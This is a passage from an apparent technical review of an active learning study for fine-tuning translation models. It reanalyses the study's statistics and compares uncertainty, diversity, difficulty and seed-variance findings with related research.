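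Perlitz and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Flores and colleagues did not, because with three runs no result could have remained significant, and they ask readers to treat the significance results with caution. By the same counting argument, each method would need seven runs for a difference to remain significant after a correction for 54 tests, even if every run of one method scored higher than every run of the other. Each active learning run took roughly 10 GPU-hours, so seven runs per method would have made the experiment much larger.

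BALD accounts for three of the seven wins and looks better than the other strategies without Flan-T5. For Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, its average beat random sampling's in 10 of 12 comparisons across the two budgets, with a mean lead of about half a point. But this comparison picks the best of six strategies after seeing the results and drops the model on which it did worst, which would make almost any strategy look good. BALD would still be a reasonable place to start in a larger trial.

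A few of the leads at 500 sentences also look real. With Gemma 2 on Filipino, four strategies beat random sampling by about 2 points. When there are only three runs, none can score further from their average than about 1.4 times their standard deviation, so the published averages and standard deviations limit how much the runs could overlap. The runs for mean token probability and core-set selection can't overlap with the random runs at all, so both strategies would pass the one-sided test. By the same reasoning, every entropy run with Flan-T5 on Filipino at 100 sentences scored at least 7 points below every random run, a loss that a one-sided test for wins does not detect.

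### One hundred random training sets

Comparing strategies can show that uncertainty sampling failed in a given setting, but it produces only one kind of training set per strategy. To find out whether uncertainty or diversity is related to the test score in general, Flores and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of 100 sentences each from the pool, then fine-tuned and tested a separate model on each subset. They did the same with subsets of 500.

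They then measured every subset in 11 ways. Four of the measures concern diversity:

- the number of different words in the subset
- the average distance of its sentences from their centre, as in the previous study's diversity measure
- DelFy computed on the English sentences
- DelFy computed on their translations

The other seven measure uncertainty. Four are the token probability, token entropy, BALD and lexical similarity scores, each averaged over the subset. The fifth is how much the model's probabilities differ between dropout runs. The last two use beam search, in which a model keeps several candidate translations at once. One averages the token probabilities of the top candidates, and the other compares the probability of the best candidate with that of a lower-ranked one.

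For each measure, they computed a Spearman correlation with the test score. This compares the subsets' ranking on the measure with the ranking of the resulting models by test score. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Nine settings and 11 measures give 99 correlations at each budget. They range from −0.21 to 0.29 at 100 sentences and from −0.25 to 0.21 at 500. If the measures were unrelated to the score, rank correlations over 100 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so about 5 of the 99 would fall outside ±0.2 by chance. The actual counts are 3 at 100 sentences and 6 at 500.

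Flores and colleagues mark one correlation as significant, the 0.29 between DelFy on the translations and the score of Flan-T5 on Afrikaans. Its p-value is about 0.003, which stays significant after correcting for the 11 measures in a setting but would not after correcting for all 99 correlations. At 500 sentences the same correlation is −0.01. Even if the 0.29 correlation were real, it would help little in choosing what to translate, because nobody can count the rare words in a translation before it is written.

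### How much would 11 useless measures explain?

Several weak measures might still predict the score well in combination, so Flores and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the test score on all 11 measures. The $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for, ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 at 100 sentences and from 0.03 to 0.20 at 500. They conclude that the measures explain only a small part of the differences in score between training sets.

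That conclusion is too generous to the measures. A regression chooses whatever weights best fit the particular scores it is given, so even a column of random digits will appear to explain a little of the variation. JoramSoch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves how much to expect when none of the predictors has any connection with the outcome and the errors follow a normal distribution. For $n$ observations and $p$ coefficients, counting the constant term, the average is

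$$E(R^2)=\frac{p-1}{n-1}$$

Each regression fits 12 coefficients, one for each of the 11 measures and one for the constant, to 100 subsets. If the measures were unrelated to the score, $R^2$ should still average 11/99, or about 0.11. The published values average 0.09 at 100 sentences and 0.11 at 500.

The spread fits chance as well. JoramSoch (2025), in *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis*, gives the variance as

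$$\operatorname{Var}(R^2)=\frac{2(p-1)(n-p)}{(n+1)(n-1)^2}=\frac{2\times 11\times 88}{101\times 99^2}\approx 0.002$$

which is a standard deviation of about 0.044. Useless measures would usually land within two standard deviations of the average, between about 0.02 and 0.20. All 18 published values do.

This comparison with chance is not in the paper, and it makes the result more negative than Flores and colleagues present it. The $R^2$ values give no sign that uncertainty and diversity explain any of the variation in the score, so an $R^2$ of 0.15 does not suggest that they explain 15 percent of it or that a better combination of measures could build on them. If we treat the 18 values as independent, an average this close to 0.11 is hard to reconcile with a true share of more than 1 or 2 percent. Random variation between training runs also limits how large any of these correlations could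 be.

### The random sets were too much alike

The correlation experiment has a serious gap, though. When a measure is an average over 100 randomly chosen sentences, it varies little between subsets, because the high and low scores in each subset mostly cancel out. Yet Flores and colleagues say they used random subsets so that the measures would "vary over a wide range of training sets".

A rough calculation of our own kind of case, which the paper does not make, shows how narrow the range is. Suppose the uncertainty scores of the 10,000 sentences in the pool follow a normal distribution, and take one standard deviation of those scores as the unit. The average score of a random subset of 100 then has a standard deviation of

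$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}}=0.1$$

Among 100 such subsets, the most uncertain one will typically be about 0.25 units above the pool's average. Uncertainty sampling takes the top 1 percent of the pool instead. The top 1 percent of a normal distribution starts at 2.33 standard deviations, and its average is the height of the curve at that point divided by 0.01:

$$\frac{\varphi(2.33)}{0.01}\approx 2.7$$

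So an actively selected set would lie about ten times as far from the average as the most extreme random set. The mismatch is just as bad at 500 sentences, where the selected set averages about 2.1 units above the pool, while random subsets have a standard deviation of only 0.045.

A useful effect could easily go unnoticed in such a narrow range. Suppose the test score rose by 0.75 points for each unit of average uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling would then gain 2 points over random sampling, as much as the largest win at 100 sentences, but the effect would typically change the score by less than a tenth of a point from one random subset to another. If other sources of variation had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is in line with the random runs for Gemma 2, the correlation between average uncertainty and score would be only about 0.12. With 100 subsets, that is barely more than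 the standard deviation of correlations that arise by chance.

It would take a very odd distribution of uncertainty scores to close a tenfold gap, though real scores will not be exactly normal. Two random sets of 100 sentences from one pool will also usually have vocabularies of similar size, even though the number of different words in a subset is not an average over sentences. A straight-line relationship is the favourable case, because if uncertainty starts to help or hurt only well above the average, no number of ordinary random subsets will reveal it.

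A better experiment would build training sets at evenly spaced levels of uncertainty, from very low to very high, much as Flores and colleagues did for difficulty in a separate experiment. The near-zero correlations here show only that small differences in uncertainty or diversity between ordinary samples do not matter, so there is no reason to redraw a random sample of 100 sentences because its average entropy is slightly low.

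The direct comparison does include the extreme sets, because the strategies picked them. That makes it better evidence on whether active learning works at these budgets, even with only three runs per method. At 100 sentences, entropy sampling scored below random sampling in five of the nine settings, and its largest lead was 1.45 points. If each unit of uncertainty generally added 0.75 points, it should have led by about 2 points in nearly every setting.

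### Information about the model, or about its translations?

BALD had the best theoretical case of the six strategies because it is meant to ignore harmless uncertainty. But its average lead with the two larger models was only about half a point, and with Flan-T5 on Filipino it lost 11 points at 100 sentences.

One possible reason is that BALD measures the wrong kind of information. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that BALD estimates how much a label would reveal about the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, whereas people want better output on the inputs they care about. A large network has many parameters, and a label can reveal a lot about some of them without changing any output that matters.

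Their extreme example models an unknown curve whose heights are strongly correlated at nearby points and hardly at all at distant ones. The task is to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but the measurements are taken at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each one provides about 0.35 units of information about the curve (natural logarithms again), because its height there was unknown. The points are so far apart that these amounts add up, to about 3.5. But the correlation between the curve's heights at 1 and 10 is $e^{-81}$, so the measurements provide practically no information about the curve between 0 and 1. With more measurements, spaced further apart, the BALD score grows without limit while the useful information shrinks to zero.

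The alternative that Bickford Smith and colleagues propose is expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. For a candidate input $x$ with a label $y$ that nobody has seen yet, and a random input $x_*$ from the task, it is

$$\text{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*,\,y}\Big[H\big[p(y_*\mid x_*)\big]-H\big[p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the output $y_*$ for the task input. The second is the uncertainty that would remain after the model learned from the candidate's label. The expectation averages the difference over the inputs the model is likely to receive and the labels the candidate might have. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) had already used the measure and traced it to a 1992 paper by the physicist David MacKay.

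Suppose a translation model is evenly split between two Afrikaans words for "capstan", and also between two ways of forming the past tense. One candidate sentence would settle the first question and another would settle the second. BALD scores the two sentences equally because each label would give $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, of information about the model. But if half of the test sentences are in the past tense and one in a thousand mentions a capstan, the past-tense sentence is more useful to translate. EPIG scores it at about 0.35 and the capstan sentence at about 0.0007.

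Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, later proved that the two scores have a fixed order:

$$\text{EPIG}(x)\le \text{BALD}(x)$$

A label gives information about the outputs only through the parameters. A low BALD score is therefore a good reason to skip a sentence, because its label can't help prediction much. A high score shows only that the label might help. Active learning selects the sentences with the highest scores, and for those the score guarantees least about how much the label will help.

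The experiments on this are in classification. In a two-dimensional problem with a budget of 50 labels, the 2023 study found that BALD got worse as the pool grew, and with 100,000 candidates it did far worse than random sampling. Larger pools contain more unusual inputs, and BALD picks them because the model's uncertainty from lack of data is highest there. EPIG did not get worse as the pool grew. It also beat BALD by a wide margin when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. With pre-trained image models, the 2024 study found that EPIG reliably beat random sampling, while BALD did not.

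The translation experiment has some of the features that cause trouble for BALD. The pool was fairly large, and its sentences came from a different source than the test sentences. BALD uses no information about the test sentences, so it cannot account for that difference. Flores and colleagues did not test EPIG, so it is only a guess that BALD's high-scoring sentences were informative about things that did not help with the test sentences. The guess fits a small gain better than it fits Flan-T5's collapse on Filipino, where entropy, probability and lexical similarity did about as badly as BALD.

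*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), from the same Oxford line of work, says that choosing data for what it reveals about the parameters in the short run is often still better than choosing at random. In the setups it examines, BALD beats plain predictive entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues review earlier results, which are mixed. BALD did well in several text classification studies, but one study of a pre-trained text classifier found no method that improved on random sampling. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuning models that handle both text and images, still uses BALD to choose training examples.

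*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also describes a weakness that BALD and EPIG share, which should be worst with few labels. Both scores depend on what label an example would get, and the model itself has to predict that label. A model that translates badly into Afrikaans is unlikely to predict well what an Afrikaans translator would write. In the paper's simple simulations, BALD's estimates were inaccurate after a handful of observations and improved as the data grew.

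Both scores also assume that the model learns from a new label by exact Bayesian updating, in which every possible setting of the parameters gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the label. Fine-tuning a language model for a few passes over 100 sentences works very differently. Bickford Smith and colleagues reduce the mismatch by keeping the pre-trained part of the network fixed and training only a small final part. *When, Where, How* (2026) avoids retraining by using models for tabular data that take labelled rows as part of their input. The method adds the candidate row to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how the predictions change. The score is zero exactly when no label would change the target prediction.

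That approach needs a short list of possible labels, which translation does not have. EPIG could still be estimated for sentences by sampling, using a formula the 2023 paper gives for cases where one can't sum over every output. The method draws outputs for the candidate and the target from the same version of the model, then compares their joint probability with their separate probabilities. If the two translations depend on the same gap in the model's knowledge, the joint probability will tend to be higher. The computation for each candidate in the pool grows with the number of target sentences times the number of model versions, though computing time may be cheap compared with a professional translator's time.

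## Are the examples a model gets wrong the best ones to train on?

Uncertainty and diversity sampling both assume that a model gains most from examples it handles badly. The Oracle experiment cast doubt on this for the worst outputs. Flores and colleagues then tested the whole range of difficulty, and the models did best after training on sentences they could already translate well or fairly well.

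The reason is less clear. The difficult sentences may come with translations that are wrong, or that are correct but too unlike anything the model would write. The sentences may also be beyond what a model of this size can learn. Most evidence on these explanations comes from tasks other than translation.

### Sorting sentences by difficulty

Flores and colleagues had each model translate the pool before any fine-tuning and scored the translations with ChrF. They sorted the sentences into tenths from worst translated to best, then fine-tuned the original model on 500 sentences from one tenth at a time, with three runs for each. The best test scores came from training on the better-translated tenths.

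Hard sentences fell further behind with 2,000 training sentences, which suggests that they weren't behind just because there were too few of them. (A tenth of a 10,000-sentence pool is only 1,000 sentences, so this run must have used a larger pool or wider groups.)

The active learning strategies mostly avoided the easiest sentences. For Gemma 2 on Afrikaans and Filipino, the original scores ranged from 0 to 100, and most strategies chose mainly sentences that scored between 10 and 60. Flores and colleagues caution that the strategies differed and that some chose sentences with a higher median score than the pool's, so not every strategy favored hard sentences.

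This explains only part of why selection fails to beat random sampling. A random sample of 500 has about 50 sentences from each tenth, so most of it also comes from outside the top two tenths. A strategy that skipped those two tenths would miss about 100 useful sentences, which should hurt its performance a little. That fits the small differences for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 better than it fits the heavy losses for Flan-T5.

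We also can't tell from the ranking whether the models learned anything from the easy sentences. Training on a translation that the model would nearly have produced anyway changes the model very little. If fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences makes a good model somewhat worse, the easiest tenth could rank highest because it changes the model least. Comparing the model's score after training on each tenth with its score before fine-tuning would show whether this happened.

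### What dataset maps found

Flores and colleagues say that their result echoes *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020). They report that the earlier paper got the largest gains from examples that a classifier labelled correctly most or all of the time, but it found nearly the opposite.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier for $E$ epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the probability $p_e$ that it gave to the correct label of an example after each one. They then computed the average and the spread:

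$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad \text{variability}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\text{confidence})^2}$$

Plotting one against the other gives a map of the dataset with three regions. Here are three invented examples, one from each region:

| Region | Probabilities after three epochs | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
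| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

They tested the regions on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which a model decides which of two names or nouns fills a blank. Training on a random third of the data gave 73.3 percent accuracy. The most ambiguous third gave 78.7 percent and the hardest third 77.9 percent, close to the 79.7 percent from the full dataset. The third that the model had most consistently classified correctly gave 70.8 percent, so the kind of example that Flores and colleagues describe as most useful did worse than a random sample.

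Swayamdipta and colleagues also found that when they cut the ambiguous set to 17 percent of the data or less, the classifier did no better than guessing, although random sets of the same size still worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this and put the classifier ahead of random sampling. The classifier apparently needed some easy examples to learn at all. But 17 percent of WinoGrande is still about 6,800 examples, and at 1 percent, or about 400, the random sets failed too. These results are therefore little evidence of which examples are best when training on only a few hundred.

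### Wrong or misaligned translations

A misaligned pair, whose reference belongs to a different sentence, will get a very low ChrF score however good the model's translation is, so sorting by score concentrates these pairs at the bottom. If 3 percent of the pool is misaligned, a random sample of 500 would contain about 15 misaligned pairs. If all of them fall in the lowest-scoring tenth of the pool, they make up 30 percent of it, and 500 pairs drawn from that tenth would include about 150.

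*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured the effect of such pairs on English–French translation by replacing some of the French references with unrelated sentences. With 40 percent replaced, the BLEU score of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) fell from 51.95 to 50.37. The much smaller Qwen2 fell from 44.80 to 42.68. GPT-2, which could already barely translate, fell from 5.08 to 1.84. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the English inputs did almost no damage.

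These losses are small for the two models that could translate, given how much of the data was wrong. But most strategies also differ from random sampling by only a point or two (on a different scale), so misaligned pairs could still matter.

The damage may also depend on the language. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, found that training Llama 2 on lower-quality machine-made translations did more harm when the model had seen a lot of the target language in pre-training. If bad references explain the difficulty result, the hardest tenth should do more damage in German than in Afrikaans or Filipino.

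Flores and colleagues inspected the Filipino pairs by hand and concluded that noise was not the reason there. They did not check the alignment of the Afrikaans and German pairs, but any misaligned pairs in those languages should cluster at the very bottom of the range. Misalignment could explain a poor result for the lowest tenth or two, but not why sentences the model translates well make better training data than those it translates moderately well.

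In a real project, people write the answers after the selection, and they may make more mistakes on the selected examples. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on this for classification in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. They had nine or ten online workers label the same 3,000 texts from each of three datasets. The workers' average accuracy was 74 percent on news articles, 79 percent on consumer complaints and 57 percent on film plots.

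Their counts allow a comparison between randomly chosen texts and texts chosen for high entropy, with randomly chosen annotators in both cases:

| Dataset | Correct labels, random texts | Correct labels, high-entropy texts |
|---|---|---|
| News | 71% | 66% |
| Complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

The gaps are small but all in the same direction. The texts that were hard for the model also seem to have been a little harder for people.

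Totakura and colleagues then compared eight methods, four of them designed for unreliable annotators. Two of the four have several people label the same text, and the other two try to pick the best annotator for each text. These kinds of methods tended to beat those that only try to pick informative examples.

The news articles and film plots were exceptions. On the news articles, with the standard budget, the three best noise-aware methods beat entropy and core-set selection by a significant margin, but their lead over random sampling was not significant (p-values of 0.08 to 0.13). The lead was significant at the other three budgets tested, one smaller and two larger. On the film plots, a noise-aware method came last. It bought about 28 labels per round, and only 13 were correct. The best method there bought four labels per round, three of them correct.

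These methods choose annotators as well as texts, so their advantage supports paying for accurate labels more than it supports any way of choosing examples. For translation, this suggests spending part of a small budget on having a second translator check the translations, even though that leaves money for fewer sentences.

### Examples the model can't learn

A correct answer can also be useless if the model can't learn from it. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found a clear case in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, they tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets. The smallest pools held 4,000 to 5,000 questions and the largest 900,000. Overall, the methods did about as well as random sampling or worse.

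Karamcheti and colleagues then trained a model on a whole pool and drew a dataset map. Between 25 and 30 percent of the questions had low confidence and low variability, which means the model kept getting them wrong throughout training. Mislabelled questions were too rare to explain this. The researchers examined 100 hard questions from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into recognizable groups. Some required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") or outside knowledge, while others had several possible answers or needed several steps of reasoning.

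Such groups of questions are called collective outliers. An ordinary outlier stands alone, whereas these questions resemble one another and make up a large part of the task. The active learning methods selected them early. Uncertainty methods did so because the model never became confident about them, and core-set selection did so because they looked different from the questions already labelled.

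To test whether the outliers caused the failure, Karamcheti and colleagues multiplied each question's confidence by its variability, removed the questions with the lowest products, and ran active learning again. After they removed half the pool, active learning was two to three times as label-efficient as random sampling. Removing 25 percent helped less, and removing 10 percent helped least.

This is good evidence that unlearnable examples can ruin active learning, but the filter removed more than outliers. In the table of invented examples above, the product is about 0.001 for the hard example, 0.03 for the easy one and 0.12 for the ambiguous one, so the filter removes the hard questions first and then the easiest. Since hard questions made up at most 30 percent of the pool, removing half the pool must have removed many others too. The filter also needs the correct answer to every question,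 so nobody could use it to decide what to label.

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, tested the same idea on text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the pool combined three datasets. Without filtering, no method consistently beat random sampling. Removing the hard-to-learn examples helped the uncertainty methods. On a fourth dataset, from outside the pool, an entropy method's lead over random sampling grew from 1.2 to 3.6 points. But on the three datasets in the pool, no method led random sampling by even one point after filtering, and a lead that small is within the variation between runs.

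Snijders and colleagues also looked at why the examples were so hard. In two of the datasets, many were mislabelled or had no clear answer. In the third, most seemed correctly labelled but required reasoning about dates or finding a detail in a long passage. A low confidence score on a dataset map doesn't show which of these reasons makes an example hard.

One of their observations weakens the outlier explanation for small budgets. BALD and the entropy method chose mainly easy examples at first and moved on to the hard ones as the training set grew. The researchers suggest that a model trained on little data estimates its own uncertainty poorly. If so, a strategy with only a few hundred labels might use them all before it reaches the outliers. A pre-trained translation model may judge its uncertainty better from the start, though, so the same delay may not occur there.

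### Correct answers too far from the model's own

Fine-tuning makes the reference answer more probable one token at a time. Each token adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. A free but correct translation with many low-probability words therefore has a strong influence on training. With only a few hundred sentences, the model may learn the peculiar wording of some references without learning anything that helps on other sentences.

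Perplexity measures this distance. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big)$$

so a model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. Zhang and Gross (2026), in *PPL-Factory*, used it to choose training examples from GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which solved 57.5 percent of the test problems beforehand and 71.4 percent after training on the full set. The table gives its accuracy after training on smaller sets.

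| Examples chosen | 1% (74 problems) | 5% (373) | 10% (747) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.1 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Medium perplexity | 58.1 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| High perplexity | 56.3 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
| PPL-Factory | 62.9 | 69.6 | 70.2 |

High-perplexity problems were the worst choice at every size. After training on 74 of them, the model scored about one point lower than before training, which could be chance on a test of 1,319 problems. But with 10 percent of the training set, choosing high-perplexity problems gave a score six points below random sampling.

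Selecting examples of medium perplexity gave no advantage on its own at 1 percent. Zhang and Gross's method, PPL-Factory, also scores only the worked solution and final answer, and it draws at random from a group of medium-perplexity examples twice as large as needed. Either change could account for its lead of nearly five points.

The comparison has no low-perplexity group at 1 percent, so it does not show whether the easiest examples are best. Zhang and Gross argue that easy examples work well when one keeps 60 to 90 percent of a dataset but carry too little information when one keeps only a few percent. This conflicts with the theory from image classification that small budgets favour easy examples. Zhang and Gross's evidence on easy examples comes from predicting Wikipedia text, though, and might not carry over to translation.

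High-perplexity examples were not always harmful either. On a set of harder, competition-level mathematics problems, the smaller Llama models trained on 10 percent of the data did about as well with high-perplexity examples as with random ones, or slightly better.

A different way of training gives the opposite result on GSM8K. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. Training makes the better attempts more likely instead of having the model imitate a reference solution. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the tenth of the problems it failed most often, its accuracy rose by 34.2 points, compared with 29.5 for a random tenth and 3.5 for the easiest tenth. The hardest problems also worked best for the other two models in the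 main comparison.

Easy problems do badly here because GRPO learns only when some attempts succeed and others fail. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, the chance of a mixed result in $G$ independent attempts is

$$1-q^G-(1-q)^G$$

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is about 34 percent for a problem the model solves 95 percent of the time and about 94 percent for one it solves 30 percent of the time. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

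The contrast suggests that difficulty alone does not make an example bad to train on. Hard problems helped when the model learned from its own successful attempts and hurt when it had to copy someone else's solution. This is only suggestive, because the two studies measured difficulty differently. Also, on Llama 3.1, the only model they share, GRPO gained 40.3 points with hard problems, only slightly more than the 39.4 with random ones. Still, of the three explanations, distance from the reference seems to fit the translation result best, because it applies to correct pairs as well as faulty ones and predicts a gradual improvement from the hardest tenth to the easiest.

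### Telling the explanations apart

Three changes to the difficulty experiment would help separate the explanations. Each would keep the sentences in the tenths where the original model put them. The table gives the expected result for the hard sentences.

| Change | If misaligned pairs are the cause | If the model can't learn the sentences | If the references are too distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove misaligned pairs | They catch up | Little change | Little change |
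| Fine-tune a much stronger model | Little change | They catch up | They partly catch up |
| Train on corrected versions of the model's own translations | They catch up | Little change | They catch up |

Flores and colleagues suggest filtering out noisy or misaligned pairs. This is the easiest of the three changes, because a bilingual reader could check 500 pairs from the lowest tenth in a few days. The second is also easy, since much stronger models than Llama 3.1 are now available. The third needs translators, but correcting a machine translation costs less than writing a new one, which is why Marmonier and colleagues chose correction for French.

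The tenths should also be matched for sentence length and subject. ChrF scores may be higher on sentences full of names and numbers, because a model can copy these, and a training set drawn from one tenth could cover the task poorly for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

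## How much of the result depends on training order and chance

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same sentences gives two different scores. The size of this difference matters because most of the translation results so far rest on three runs per method. Flores and colleagues measured it and found more variation between runs on the same sentences than between different sets of sentences. Their data support the claim that changing the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) moves the score more than swapping one random sample for another. Their own conclusion, that the order of the training sentences matters more than their content, is broader than the data support.

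### Ten subsets, ten shuffles

For each model and language, Flores and colleagues drew ten random subsets of 100 sentences. They fine-tuned ten models on each subset, with a different seed each time so that the sentences came in a different order. They then did the same with subsets of 500. Write $p_{ij}$ for the ChrF score of the $j$-th run on the $i$-th subset, $\bar p_i$ for that subset's average, and $\bar p$ for the average of all 100 runs. With $G=10$ subsets and $N=10$ runs on each, the variance splits into two parts:

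$$\frac{1}{NG}\sum_{i,j}(p_{ij}-\bar p)^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{NG}\sum_{i,j}(p_{ij}-\bar p_i)^2}_{\text{within subsets}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}(\bar p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between subsets}}$$

The part within subsets made up 53 to 90 percent of the total with 100 sentences and 65 to 94 percent with 500.

If 80 percent of the variation is within subsets, the choice of sentences accounts for less than the remaining 20 percent. An average of ten runs still contains some luck, so ten equally good subsets would have slightly different averages, and the formula would include those differences in the variation between subsets.

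Flores and colleagues do not correct for this, but the correction takes only a few steps. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance that a change of seed causes on one subset, and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance in how good the subsets really are, meaning the scores they would average over endlessly many runs. On average the two parts then come to

$$\text{within}=\frac{9}{10}\,\sigma_w^2,\qquad \text{between}=\frac{9}{10}\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{10}\Big)$$

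If the subsets made no difference at all, $\sigma_b^2$ would be zero and the within share would still be only 90/99, or 91 percent. For a published within share $s$, dividing one part by the other gives

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_w^2}=\frac{1-s}{s}-\frac{1}{10}$$

With $s=0.80$, the ratio is $0.25-0.10=0.15$. The choice of subset then accounts for $0.15/1.15$, or about 13 percent, of the variance of a single run. With $s=0.53$, the ratio is 0.787 and the share is about 44 percent. The table gives the same correction for every setting.

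| Setting | Within subsets, 100 sentences | Due to the subset, corrected | Within subsets, 500 sentences | Due to the subset, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Afrikaans | 81% | 12% | 79% | 14% |
| Flan-T5, German | 83% | 9% | 81% | 12% |
| Flan-T5, Filipino | 75% | 19% | 93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, Afrikaans | 71% | 24% | 92% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, German | 81% | 12% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, Filipino | 90% | 1% | 80% | 13% |
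| Gemma 2, Afrikaans | 80% | 13% | 84% | 8% |
| Gemma 2, German | 53% | 44% | 65% | 30% |
| Gemma 2, Filipino | 71% | 24% | 80% | 13% |

The corrected shares average 18 percent with 100 sentences and 10 percent with 500. This drop makes sense because larger random samples from one pool resemble each other more. The three zeros are settings where the averages differed less than they usually would by chance alone.

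Ten subsets are too few to estimate any of these figures precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 43 percent for the 13 percent figure, and from about 23 to 75 percent for the 44 percent figure. Even so, with 100 sentences, the differences between subsets are statistically significant at the 5 percent level in eight of the nine settings under a standard F-test, though only barely in one of the eight.

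These differences are small in points. The runs of Gemma 2 on random samples had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points. If a typical run varies by 0.6 points and the subset accounts for 18 percent of the variance, the standard deviation due to the subset is about 0.25 points. The best of 100 random subsets would then score about 0.6 points above an average one. This limit doesn't apply to the more extreme sets that selection strategies build.

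### What the noise hides

The noise also changes how to read the near-zero correlations between the test score and a subset's uncertainty or diversity. In that experiment, Flores and colleagues trained only one model on each of the 100 subsets. A measure of the subset can't predict the luck of that one run. Its correlation with the score is therefore

$$\text{corr}(\text{measure},\text{score})=\text{corr}(\text{measure},\text{subset quality})\times\sqrt{\rho}$$

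where $\rho$ is the share of the variance due to the subset. With $\rho=0.13$, the square root is 0.36, so a measure that ranked the subsets perfectly by quality would still correlate with the scores at only about 0.36. Even for Gemma 2 on German the ceiling is 0.66.

The experiment would usually miss a useful but imperfect measure. If average entropy had a correlation of 0.5 with subset quality, which would be a valuable discovery, its expected correlation with the score would be 0.18. With 100 subsets and the correction that Flores and colleagues applied for testing 11 measures, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. The experiment would therefore have had roughly a 15 percent chance of detecting the effect in any one setting.

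The nine settings together are stronger evidence. If some measure had that correlation of 0.5 in every setting, it would explain a quarter of the variance due to the subset, or about 4 percent of the total variance with 100 sentences. The regressions on all 11 measures are consistent with a true share of at most 1 or 2 percent of the total. So the data are evidence against a moderate effect across all models and languages, but they can't rule out a moderate effect in some of them or a weak effect in all of them.

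More runs per subset would raise the ceiling. With $m$ runs on each subset, the share of the variance in the subsets' average scores that comes from the subsets is

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For $\rho=0.13$ and ten runs, this is 0.60, and the highest possible correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.77. Training ten times on each of 100 subsets would take 1,000 runs per setting.

### Is it really the order?

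Flores and colleagues checked that each seed shuffled the sentences differently, but a seed often controls other things too, such as which parts of the network dropout switches off and the starting values of any newly added weights. In some programs it doesn't control the order. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, reports that its seed changed the initial weights and dropout while all three runs went through the data in the same order.

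In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of data order from that of initialization. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on four classification datasets. One seed set the order of the data, and another set the initial values of the final layer, which held 0.0006 percent of the model's weights. For each of the three smaller datasets, they trained all 625 combinations of 25 orders and 25 initializations.

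On the smallest dataset, which has 2,500 examples and tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across all runs. It was still 6.6 points on average with the initialization fixed, and 6.7 with the order fixed. Fixing either one removed hardly any of the variation, so most of it came from how the two combined. Some runs on the smaller datasets failed and scored about as well as always guessing the most common class, which made the spread especially wide.

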